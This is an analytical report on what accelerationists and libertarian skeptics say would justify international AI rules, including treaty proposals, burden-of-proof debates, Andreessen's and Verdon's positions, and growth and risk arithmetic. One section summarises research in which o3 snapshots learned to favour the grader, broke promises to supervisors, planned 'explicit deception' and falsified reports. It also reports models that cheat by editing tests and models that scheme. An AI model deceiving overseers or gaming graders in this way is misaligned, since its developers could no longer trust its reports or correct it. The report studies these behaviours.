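# What accelerationists and libertarian regulation skeptics say would justify international AI rules

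## The people, the rules in dispute and what a condition must say

International AI rules are arrangements between states that range from regular talks to binding limits checked by inspectors. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, oppose binding rules, as do many technology investors and libertarian policy writers. Some of these opponents have said or implied what would lead them to accept a rule they now reject. This report calls such a statement a condition. A condition's usefulness depends on when it would be met as well as what it requires, because evidence that arrives with the damage comes too late to prevent it.

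### The groups

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in May 2022, when the physicist Guillaume Verdon announced it under the name Beff Jezos. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* records that several replies asked what e/acc was. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours forms of matter that capture energy and spread, and that life, intelligence and capitalism are all products of that tendency. Its policy argument borrows the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster the more its members vary in fitness. The *Notes* apply this to society, arguing that a regulator who makes firms more alike slows everyone's progress. They add that regulators cannot foresee the effects of their actions because they work from crude models of a chaotic system, and that even total surveillance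 would not fix this.

Fisher's theorem is weak support for the policy because it describes how quickly selection improves a population that survives. It doesn't rule out a single error that destroys the whole population, which is what worries supporters of AI treaties. The *Notes* object to "over-regulating", which leaves room for some regulation, but they name no circumstance in which control from above would be better. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a variant of accelerationism called d/acc, which would speed up defensive and decentralised technology first.

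Techno-optimist investors, the best known of whom is Marc Andreessen, reach similar conclusions but rely less on arguments from physics. They expect AI to bring growth and better lives, and their firms own shares in companies that AI rules would bind.

The libertarian think tanks are older than e/acc, and AI is the latest subject of their long dispute with regulators. They include the R Street Institute and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, both in Washington, and Reason, a libertarian magazine with a research foundation. Adam Thierer of R Street, who earlier worked at the Mercatus Center and the Cato Institute, is among their most productive authors. A running list that Thierer kept until April 2025 has well over a hundred entries on AI and robotics. Most concern American bills, hearings and executive orders. Only a handful deal with arrangements between countries, among them *The Trouble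 With AI Safety Treaties*, which Thierer wrote with Keegan McBride in January 2025. This matters because a test that a writer sets for a bill in Texas does not necessarily apply to a treaty with China.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson are economists at George Mason University, where Mercatus is also based. They approach AI risk with economic tools such as formal models, market prices and legal liability. Dean Ball, a policy writer who spent part of 2025 in the Trump White House, is close to the think tanks and has written with Thierer against state AI laws.

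These differences affect what could change a person's mind. Proof that a model is dangerous might persuade an economist who only doubts the danger, but it gives no reason to concede to someone who thinks regulators can never understand a complex economy.

### The ladder of international rules

Proposals for international rules can be ranked roughly by how much a government would have to give up. Dialogue ranks lowest, because states that take part give up little more than time. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first session of the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought all 193 member states to Geneva in the summer of 2026.

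An incident channel is a line governments use to warn each other when something goes wrong. The United States and China agreed to create one in September 2026, alongside a regular dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other.

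Shared testing standards let governments measure AI systems in the same way, so that one country can interpret another's results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union. It completed its first guidance document in 2026. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the document advises outside testers on how to choose benchmarks, keep results comparable and bring out a model's full capabilities. Such guidance is soft law, meaning norms and standards that no court enforces.

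A ban on a particular use goes further, because a government has to give something up. The main current attempt concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 the 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons failed to authorise treaty negotiations. The convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that the existing law of war already covers such weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), an expert group will instead draft a text in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

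Limits on training would restrict how companies build frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China to delay AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task until someone can build it safely. The agreement would measure each training run by its compute, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since by the proposal's own figures the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute. To prevent secret runs, the agreement would ban anyone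 from keeping more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

The most far-reaching proposals call for an agency with inspectors. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to inspect systems and require audits of any project above a certain threshold of capability or compute. Antonelli (2026) reported in *Cientistas pedem órgão global para fiscalizar sistemas de IA avançada* that about 400 scientists asked for an international oversight body in October 2026. Training limits and inspectors tend to be proposed together, since a limit between rivals means little if neither can check the other. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) pairs its restrictions with a verification authority whose employees would carry out the inspections.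 This authority could be a technical body with staff from the signatory countries.

Governments don't have to climb the ladder in order. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect many overlapping institutions with different members and purposes, none in charge of the rest. They also expect early progress to come from nonbinding agreements, because treaties take a long time to negotiate and ratify. Under such an arrangement, a government can take some rungs and skip others.

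The Trump administration has accepted some levels of international cooperation on AI and rejected others. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation takes part in the testing network and, according to NIST (2026), intends to advocate for American interests there. Before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected to exchange testing methods with China, and confirmed the agreement on an alert channel. Yet ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had expressed reluctance to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. His administration also opposed the mandate for a weapons treaty. It therefore means little to call someone an opponent of international AI rules without specifying which level of cooperation they reject.

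### Who carries the burden of proof

Much of the dispute is about what should happen while a technology's harms are uncertain. Permissionless innovation is the view that people may try new technologies by default. Thierer (2017), in *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything*, defines it as a presumption that holds unless someone makes "a compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm, and says any problems can be dealt with later. Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation*, from the Mercatus Center, puts the burden of proof on those who want precautionary regulation. The precautionary principle, as an essay on the economics website Econlib describes it, instead requires innovators to show that their work is harmless before they go ahead.

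Thierer prefers historical evidence. In Reason's *Beyond Permissionless Innovation*, he points out that early planes, trains and cars were dangerous, and that a strict precautionary rule would have banned them all. Engineers made them safer by learning from failures. Critics also say the precautionary principle has a "paralysing effect" on decisions, a complaint that OECD's *The PP and innovation* discusses. The principle's defenders answer that precaution only means acting against possible harms before there is full certainty. Gilad Rosner and Vian Bakir, whose white paper on AI policy is the subject of Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, object to opponents who treat any such precaution as luddism.

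Both camps are milder in practice than their slogans. Reason accepts testing, certification and even some regulation, and Thierer grants that the precautionary principle comes in many versions, not all of them rigid. On advanced AI, they disagree most sharply about whether people could recover from a mistake. Trial and error worked for aviation because a crash killed the people on one plane and left others to study the wreck. Scher and colleagues argue that the hardest problems of controlling AI will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, people would have no chance to fix those problems afterward. If AI failures instead resemble plane crashes, a halt that might last decades would give up large benefits to prevent comparatively little harm.

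A burden of proof also leaves open how much proof is enough. Thierer asks for "evidence of concrete potential harm and not fear of worst-case hypotheticals". The word "potential" means that the damage need not have happened yet. Elsewhere his test is harm that is tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. But he admits that neither side has produced a widely shared definition of technological harm, so two honest people could disagree about whether the same evidence met the burden. He also prefers remedies that respond to problems over rules that anticipate them, and thinks that governance of new technology will be mostly soft law in any case. It seems to follow, though he does not say so, that a critic who proved the harm might still win only guidelines and shared standards from him, which are on the lower rungs of the ladder.

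### What a condition must say

A condition can concern the hazard, the regulator or the rule. A hazard condition, such as Thierer's "compelling case", requires proof of the harm. A regulator condition requires proof that the authority understands what it governs and will stay within its powers. The objections in the *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* are of this type. They concern what officials can know and what happens when the people at the top are corrupt, so a laboratory test of a dangerous model would not answer them.

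A rule condition requires proof that the measure would work and that others would comply. It matters more for international rules than for domestic ones, because a government can fine a company that breaks the law, but no comparable authority can penalize the United States or China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused without China, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A skeptic could accept everything they say about the danger and still reject a pause for that reason.

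Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that limits on the development and release of frontier AI can be designed so that outsiders can verify and audit them. That would meet part of a condition for accepting international rules, but it would not show that Beijing or Washington would let the auditors in. Demands for proof of compliance can also become circular, because compliance with a treaty can't be observed before the treaty exists. Scher and colleagues partly address this problem with a staged plan in which states begin with smaller steps and build up to the full agreement. Each step would give some evidence about whether the next could hold.

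A usable condition of any kind must specify what evidence its author demands, which rule that evidence would justify, who could observe the evidence, and how early it would come. The lead time is the time between the arrival of the evidence and the damage that the rule should prevent.

Suppose an investor writes: "If testing institutes in three countries each find that a model can copy itself out of a secure computer and keep running elsewhere without human help, I will support a treaty that requires this test before any release." This condition specifies the evidence, a result reproduced by three institutes, and the rule, a compulsory test before release. The institutes could see the result for themselves before the public has the model, which leaves some lead time, though perhaps not much if the developer already uses the model internally. People may think the condition too strict or too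 lenient, but they can check whether it has been met.

Suppose a second investor writes, "I would support global regulation if AI proved to be truly dangerous." This investor sounds more generous than the first but specifies no evidence, particular rule, observer or date, and so could accept or reject any treaty, whatever happened, without contradicting the statement.

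## Marc Andreessen: a testable hypothesis of danger

Marc Andreessen helped create the Mosaic web browser while at the University of Illinois and later co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In June 2023 he published an essay of nearly 7,000 words on AI. He wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023).

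In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) asks people who think AI could wipe out humanity what their testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He complains that the only answer he usually gets is "You can't prove it won't happen!"

Andreessen asks for more specific evidence than proof that AI is "truly dangerous", but he doesn't state a complete condition for accepting a rule. He never writes that he would accept one if someone answered his questions, and he doesn't say which rule the answers would justify. It seems fair to infer that good answers would persuade him, since he calls the fear of extinction "non-scientific" because it lacks them.

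Another argument in the essay makes the inference less secure. Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error". He writes that evolution shaped animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says it has no goals because it isn't alive, and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. If this is a point about concepts, no experiment could count against it. The three questions only make sense if Andreessen is predicting how AI systems will behave, a prediction that could turn out wrong.

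The essay is also inconsistent about what AI is like. Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy, points out that Andreessen first promises AI tutors with infinite patience and compassion, then dismisses the danger by saying AI is just code. Andreessen could reply that a tutor only has to act patiently, but his opponents could likewise say that a machine that only acts as if it had a harmful goal can still do harm.

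### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen explains support for AI regulation with economists' account of Prohibition in the United States. Baptists campaigned against alcohol out of conviction, and bootleggers profited when legal sales ended. He compares people who sincerely fear an AI disaster to the Baptists. His bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and from open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. He thinks people paid by universities, think tanks or activist groups to attack AI are probably bootleggers too. His main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. He writes that its supporters wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but that the same banks are now much larger.

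Andreessen thinks the bootleggers win "even when the Baptists are right", so proof of danger would not be enough to persuade him to support a rule. Its supporters would also have to show that it wouldn't hand the market to a few large companies. That would be hard for some international proposals. A treaty under which governments approved a handful of American and Chinese developers would look much like the cartel he describes.

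The account also gives Andreessen a reason to discount evidence because of who produced it. Many of the people who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour work for a large AI company or earn their living from safety research. But he says that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments should be considered on their merits.

### What he accepts about misuse and China

Andreessen rejects four of five commonly cited risks: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society through harmful speech, end employment or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile states to cause harm. He proposes enforcing existing criminal law and using AI for defence, for example against cyberattacks and biological weapons.

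Andreessen thinks a ban on AI would be futile as well as harmful. Plutonium is hard to get, but anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and papers. To stop it from spreading, he writes, might take "a world government monitoring and controlling all computers". His argument fits small models better than frontier models, which require large numbers of specialised chips. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would exempt small collections of chips. Andreessen's objection would be stronger if better methods let small groups train dangerous models on a few chips, because inspectors would then have to watch many more people.

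His position on China is a more direct obstacle to international rules. He calls Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk, since he believes the Communist Party wants AI as a tool to control populations and intends to spread it abroad. His strategy is the one he attributes to Ronald Reagan in the Cold War: "We win, they lose." He wants American and Western AI to dominate even inside China, and he would have to give up that aim to accept a treaty that held both countries to the same limit. He names no discovery about AI that would make him prefer such a treaty. Discovering that a system would threaten whoever built it should, because the country that built it first would then be in danger.

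### The cost of slowing down

Andreessen went further in October 2023 with the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Most of it sets out his faith in technology and his aversion to regulation, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He writes, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and calls the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder", as quoted by 404 Media. TechSpot's *Marc Andreessen publishes manifesto* lists his examples of deaths that AI could prevent, including those from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire.

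If he is right, a rule that delays AI needs evidence that it would prevent more deaths than the delay would cause. Suppose, for illustration, that a rule delays AI by a year and 100,000 people die whom AI would have saved, but the rule also makes a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people less likely. The rule saves lives on average if it lowers the probability of that catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1 percent of 100 million is 100,000. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, a reduction of more than about 0.001 percentage points would be enough.

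The harm done by delay is therefore a stronger argument against restrictions aimed at small or unlikely harms than against precautions against extinction. It is also a weak argument against the more limited forms of international cooperation, since a hotline between governments doesn't delay any medicine. The coverage of the manifesto quotes no estimate of the lives at stake, and the word "murder" suggests that Andreessen might refuse to trade them against anything. His claim that any deceleration will lead to deaths is also a prediction, and his three questions apply to it as well, including the question of what would falsify it.

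### Regulating use, and marginal risk

Andreessen comes closest to stating an explicit condition in a remark about crime. He writes that he knows of no proposed bad use of AI that isn't already illegal, but "if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use". The evidence would be a harmful use that existing law doesn't cover, and the rule would be a ban on it. Police, companies and researchers could all notice such a use, but they would notice it in time only if someone foresaw it before a criminal tried it.

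The remark relies on a distinction between regulating how people use AI and regulating how companies develop it. A rule on use would punish, for example, a person who breaks into a bank's computers with the help of AI. A rule on development would set requirements for companies while they build a model, or forbid them to build one above a certain size. Andreessen wants companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and he wants no regulatory barriers to open source.

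According to a notice below the essay, its views are Andreessen's and not his firm's, but Andreessen Horowitz has argued similarly in its policy work. The firm wants governments to regulate harmful uses of AI but not its development, and it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest models. Andreessen didn't apply this distinction to treaties. If he did, a ban on a kind of weapon would count as a rule on use, and he might consider it, although he expects AI to make wars less deadly. Limits on training would count as rules on development, as would most of what inspectors would enforce.

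The firm has also asked lawmakers to look at marginal risk, which is the danger an AI system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Andreessen reasons similarly about fake videos. He notes that people could alter images before AI, and nobody concluded that Photoshop should be illegal.

A hypothetical trial shows how someone could measure marginal risk. A testing institute recruits 200 volunteers with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. One hundred of them may use books and the internet, and the other hundred may also use a new AI model. Ten people in the first group succeed and twelve in the second. The marginal risk is the difference of two percentage points, not the 12 percent success rate that a headline might report. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be chance.

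A year later the institute repeats the trial with a more capable model, and 40 people in the AI group succeed. The difference is now 30 points, far more than chance would explain. If 50 people a year attempted the real task and succeeded at the same rates, the model would raise expected successes from 5 to 20, a marginal risk of 15 more successes a year before counting any improvement in defences.

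This is a reasonable way to avoid blaming AI for what people can already do with a library. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. If a developer compares each new model with everything already on sale, including last year's models, then five releases that each add six points will take the success rate from 10 to 40 percent without any release looking alarming. A baseline fixed at a particular date avoids this. When older tools don't pose a danger at all, the whole risk is marginal. This would be true of an AI system that hid its intentions from the company that runs it, since no search engine has ever done that.

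The firm's demand for evidence of marginal risk is also hard to reconcile with its view that governments should regulate only how models are used. A government limited to regulating use can't require anyone to test a model's marginal risk before release, so the evidence would depend on developers who volunteer to produce it.

### The firm's financial interest

Andreessen has money at stake in how AI is regulated. He ends the essay by saying that he and his firm are "thrilled to back" as many AI engineers as they can. Next to a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), the firm's site announces investments that include the AI companies Cognition and TypeSafe AI. The podcaster Harry Stebbings said in an interview transcribed by Versolexis that the firm manages more than $90 billion. Rules that slowed AI development or burdened startups could reduce the value of such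 holdings. Andreessen's views on regulation have stayed much the same. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) summarises a June 2026 conversation in which he still named regulation among the main barriers to progress.

Andreessen is also a bootlegger by the standard he applies to salaried critics of AI. Jacobs remarks that he never examines his own motives, but this doesn't make his questions bad ones. Some investors with similar interests disagree with him, which suggests that financial interest doesn't determine an investor's position. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, from Point Nine, a venture firm that also invests in AI startups, agrees completely with his list of benefits but disputes what follows.

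### A hypothesis that could have failed

Researchers have stated several hypotheses about dangerous AI that experiments could refute. One is that a system can learn a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. In a well-known demonstration, an agent received a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video game level, and it learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. Another is that AI models will scheme, which means pretending to share their developers' aims while pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports behaviour consistent with this in controlled tests of frontier models.

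*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) comes close to the kind of evidence Andreessen asked for. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what people intend, but it might instead learn to do whatever the grader rewards. The study tested whether training produces this tendency, which the researchers call reward-seeking.

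The two are hard to tell apart because both kinds of model behave well when the grader rewards good behaviour. The researchers therefore needed a case in which the grader rewarded the opposite of what the developer wanted. A capable model might disbelieve a case described in the prompt or recognise it as a test, so the researchers changed what the model took to be true by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.

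They trained two copies of each model. One copy's documents stated that the grader preferred a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. If *R* is the rate at which a copy shows the behaviour, the measure of reward-seeking is

*R*(grader for, leadership against) − *R*(grader against, leadership for).

The score is positive when the model's behaviour favours the grader, negative when it favours the leadership, and about zero when neither party influences it. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds so that shifts would still be visible when a behaviour was already very common or very rare.

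The contrast between the two copies is essential because in early trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, the models tended to assume that the other parties agreed with it. The researchers also checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different party: the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks.

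They then applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a single training run without safety training. The first tests concerned programming habits with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots sided with the grader more strongly on average. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and the leadership, so they had not simply become more responsive to any preference they had read about.

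Another test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then faced a coding task it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table gives the share of attempts in which it broke the promise, out of about 300 per condition.

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
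|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot often broke its promise even before it saw any of the documents. The first set of documents barely changed that rate, while the second nearly eliminated the behaviour. In both cases the model mostly did what the grader wanted according to the documents, against the stated wishes of the company's leadership. In one transcript selected by the researchers, the model called its own plan "explicit deception" in its written reasoning and then carried it out. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, also showed a small difference for the early snapshot and a large one for the late snapshot.

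Højmark and colleagues also tested two models whose training by the research group Redwood had taught them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On one programming habit, the average shift towards the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than that one way of cheating.

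The increase over time comes from only one training run of one model family. The tasks were mostly short programming exercises, and the snapshots weren't the finished product that OpenAI sold. Training on invented documents might change a model in unintended ways, and more capable models might notice that someone had implanted the information. The method also took a lot of adjustment before it worked reliably. The researchers say that if it found no reward-seeking in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was free of it or hadn't absorbed the documents.

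### Whether the result answers Andreessen

The study gives a clear answer to his first question. It predicted that reinforcement learning would make a model more sensitive to what its grader wants, and it specified how to measure this. It didn't need to claim that the model is alive or has feelings, because it defines reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour changes when its information changes, for example after training on documents about its grader.

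The method only partly answers the question of falsification. The prediction would have failed for o3 if the late snapshot had been no more sensitive to the grader than the early one. But a negative result for a new model would be ambiguous, so the method is better at confirming reward-seeking than at ruling it out. The third question remains open because nobody has established what score would mark the start of a danger zone. Højmark and colleagues offer a start by suggesting that developers could watch for a sudden rise during training as an early warning.

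Andreessen's literal question, however, was about a different hypothesis, that AI will decide to kill humanity. A broken promise about a file-editing tool is very far from that. He could accept every number in the study and still say that the catastrophic claim is as untested as before. Researchers can test parts of that claim, such as whether models acquire unintended goals and whether they conceal them, and evidence on those parts has begun to arrive. They can't safely test the whole claim, because the decisive experiment would be the catastrophe itself, so if Andreessen wants that evidence, it can't come in time to help anyone.

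The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised a different objection in a reply to the essay. He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl nuclear plant didn't want it to melt down. People built, owned and operated the reactor, and it had no desires, but they still lost control of it. On this view, Andreessen asked for evidence about the wrong thing, since a disaster doesn't require a machine that wants one. Patel also argued that much of the harm from China developing AI first would come from neglecting alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. If so, the Chinese threat that Andreessen fears is partly the loss of control that he calls superstition. But this neglect is not certain, because a government that wants AI to enforce its politics has strong reasons to make it obedient.

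Chernobyl also helps show what is right about Andreessen's demand. Engineers can calculate and measure when a reactor is becoming unstable, and an inspector can check a plant against those limits. An AI treaty would need something similar, so its supporters have as much reason as Andreessen to find out where the danger zone begins. If they can't say what observation would show that a system is dangerous, they can't tell inspectors what to look for or governments when it would be safe to lift a restriction. And if they can't say what would prove them wrong, the restriction might last forever, no matter how many lives are lost or how much growth it prevents.

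They would also need access to the models. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, so other researchers can repeat the experiments on those models, but only OpenAI can provide the unfinished versions of o3. o3 had been on the market for more than a year when the results appeared. A developer that ran the same test during training could get the warning before release, in time to act on it. A law requiring the test would be a rule on development, which Andreessen's plan does not allow for.

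## Guillaume Verdon and Vitalik Buterin: when to slow AI down

Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc under the pseudonym Beff Jezos, and Vitalik Buterin, who proposed d/acc, debated on a podcast in March 2026. Both want technology to advance, and both fear that AI will concentrate power in a few hands. They disagree about whether anyone should be able to slow AI down. Buterin has described a worldwide pause that he would support if milder rules proved too weak. Verdon thinks an attempt to stop AI would bring about the tyranny he fears most.

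### Verdon's case for growth

Verdon worked on quantum computing at Google before he founded Extropic, a startup that designs AI chips, so a treaty that limited AI chips could hurt his business. Extropic had raised about $14 million by December 2024, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). In 2026 he explained his views at length to Steve Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, on Hsu's podcast Manifold.

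Verdon's argument starts from free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work. A living thing has to capture free energy to maintain itself and grow. It also has to predict its surroundings, since an unexpected event could kill it, and more complex surroundings take more intelligence to predict. Things that do both well tend to outlast those that don't. He thinks the same is true of companies, cultures and civilisations, and he uses the slogan "accelerate or die" to mean that a society that stands still will eventually lose its place to one that keeps growing.

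Verdon also treats growth as the measure of what is good. He ranks civilisations on the Kardashev scale, a logarithmic measure of their energy use. The name e/acc is a response to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to look for the best ways to help others. Verdon objects to the version that adds up pleasure and subtracts pain. He regards pain as a rough signal that a creature may not survive, and would rather aim at survival directly.

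AI matters to this argument because it adds minds. Verdon describes discovery as a Poisson process, in which each mind has a constant chance of a breakthrough at any moment. If *N* minds each average *λ* breakthroughs a year, together they average *λN*, so ten times as many minds make ten times as many discoveries. Under this model, limiting AI means losing the discoveries those extra minds would have made, such as a way to make nuclear fusion work.

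The formula leaves out discoveries that end the process. Connor Leahy, an AI safety campaigner, pressed Verdon on this in an earlier debate. According to a viewer's notes, *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, Leahy said that people who keep rolling dice without removing the bad faces will eventually roll death. If each year of fast progress carried a 1 percent chance of an unrecoverable disaster, civilisation would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a century (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

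Hsu put a milder version of the objection to Verdon, that we should keep as much variety as possible but make the worst outcomes as unlikely as possible. Verdon replied that nobody can do both, because the extremes that bring disasters also bring the best inventions. That isn't always true, since a drug company can test thousands of compounds on cells before it gives one to a patient, which keeps the variety and prevents most of the deaths. Verdon also compared accelerationists to investors, who take calculated risks and grow richer than people who keep their money at home. But investors' wealth only compounds if they never lose all of it.

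Verdon told Hsu that he wants civilisation to last as long as possible, which gives him a reason to care about this. If civilisation could last a million years, a four-year delay would use up 0.0004 percent of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of early extinction by more than 0.0004 percentage points. Verdon could answer that delay has dangers too, and he mentions an asteroid that a slower civilisation might be unable to deflect. That is a fair reason to compare the two risks, but it doesn't show that faster is always safer.

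What tends to survive also isn't necessarily good. An army may outlast the village it destroys, but that doesn't make the destruction good. This distinction affects which evidence could persuade Verdon. He hopes that people and machines will help each other, and he expects AI to improve human health and intelligence. But he also says he is at peace with futures in which some machines have no connection to humans. Proof that AI would gradually replace people would convince many others to slow down, but it might not convince him.

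### Concentrated power and a Second Amendment for AI

Verdon most fears a wide gap in AI capability. A government or company with far better AI than everyone else could predict what others would do and use that to control them. He expects restrictions on AI to create such a gap. To stop development everywhere, an authority would need power over every country and every stock of chips, since any group it missed could keep building. That much power would attract people who wanted it for themselves. Even if the founders were honest, someone could take over the whole system by taking over its centre. On Manifold, Verdon imagined a world government that had the only advanced AI and used it to make the public consent to anything. He said, "I would rather die than let that outcome happen".

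Verdon's alternative is a "Second Amendment for AI". The Second Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to bear arms, and he wants similar protection for the right to own AI computing power. He would also extend the First Amendment, which protects free speech, to what AI systems write. He wants a smaller gap between ordinary people and large institutions, with each person owning an AI that nobody else controls, though he doesn't think everyone needs a supercomputer at home.

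Some treaties would be compatible with part of Verdon's position. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring, which is probably enough for a personal AI. A limit on the largest developers could also narrow the gap between them and smaller rivals. If the leader has a million chips and a small rival has a thousand, a cap of 10,000 chips each would cut the leader's advantage from a thousandfold to tenfold. Verdon would still object to the inspectors, because they would hold some of the power that the developers had lost.

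His own remedy is to spread AI through open-source models and competition, which works only if rivals can keep up. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Buterin explained why they might not. If every AI project grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same, but if growth is faster than exponential, the leader's relative advantage grows.

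A simple model shows how quickly this can happen. A project's capability, *x*, grows at the rate *x*², so a more capable project also grows by a larger percentage. A project that starts at *x*₀ reaches *x*₀/(1 − *x*₀*t*) at time *t*. If one project starts at 1.1 and another at 1, the first has a 10 percent lead. By *t* = 0.9 it has reached 110 and the other only 10, making it 11 times as capable.

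Nobody knows whether AI will grow like this, and rivals who copy the leader's methods would slow the divergence. But if AI does grow this way, acceleration would produce the concentration of power that Verdon wants to prevent, so evidence of a rapidly growing lead should trouble him by his own standard. On Manifold, he responded to one company being ahead by encouraging competitors to catch up.

### What would change Verdon's mind

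In the Manifold interview, Verdon named no discovery that would make him accept a pause or a treaty. When an interviewer asked whether he would want China to pause if the United States did, he replied that even with a deal between them, "secretly they wouldn't pause", because AI is too valuable. He also rejected the comparison with nuclear weapons, which he called purely destructive. He thinks the answer to harmful uses of AI is better AI to protect computers and people.

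Verdon came closest to stating a condition in a remark about regulation in general. He said that some regulation might be acceptable, but that nothing on offer had the right scope and that "no regulation is best until we figure out" how the technology works. He didn't say how much understanding would be enough, who would judge it or which rule would follow. Supporters of precaution cite ignorance about AI as a reason to wait, whereas Verdon treats it as a reason to leave developers alone. His condition might also be met too late, since engineers often learn how a technology fails by studying a failure.

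Verdon gave Leahy a similar answer. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate*, a viewer's account, reports that Verdon agreed governments should perhaps ban some technologies but thought it "far too early" for AI policy. When Leahy asked how anyone would know the right time, Verdon said only that it wasn't now. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy*, another commentary, suggests that Verdon "more often talk price". Once he accepts that some bans could be right, he still has to say how much danger would justify one.

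The viewer, who leans towards e/acc in practice, did give an example of what would count as a warning. If someone trained an AI to collect diamonds in Minecraft and it hacked the computer it was running on instead, the viewer would probably want to slow down and find out why. A developer could observe that in a laboratory, long before a similar system controlled anything important.

Verdon's other beliefs make it hard for him to do the same. He thinks people tend to bring about the futures they imagine, an idea he calls hyperstition, so he advises people who fear an AI disaster to stop thinking about it. On this view, someone who tests AI for dangerous abilities may help to create them. This is partly true, because a company that trains a model to attack computers gives it that ability. But ignoring dangers can't be a general rule, because nobody could build the asteroid defence Verdon wants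 without thinking about asteroids.

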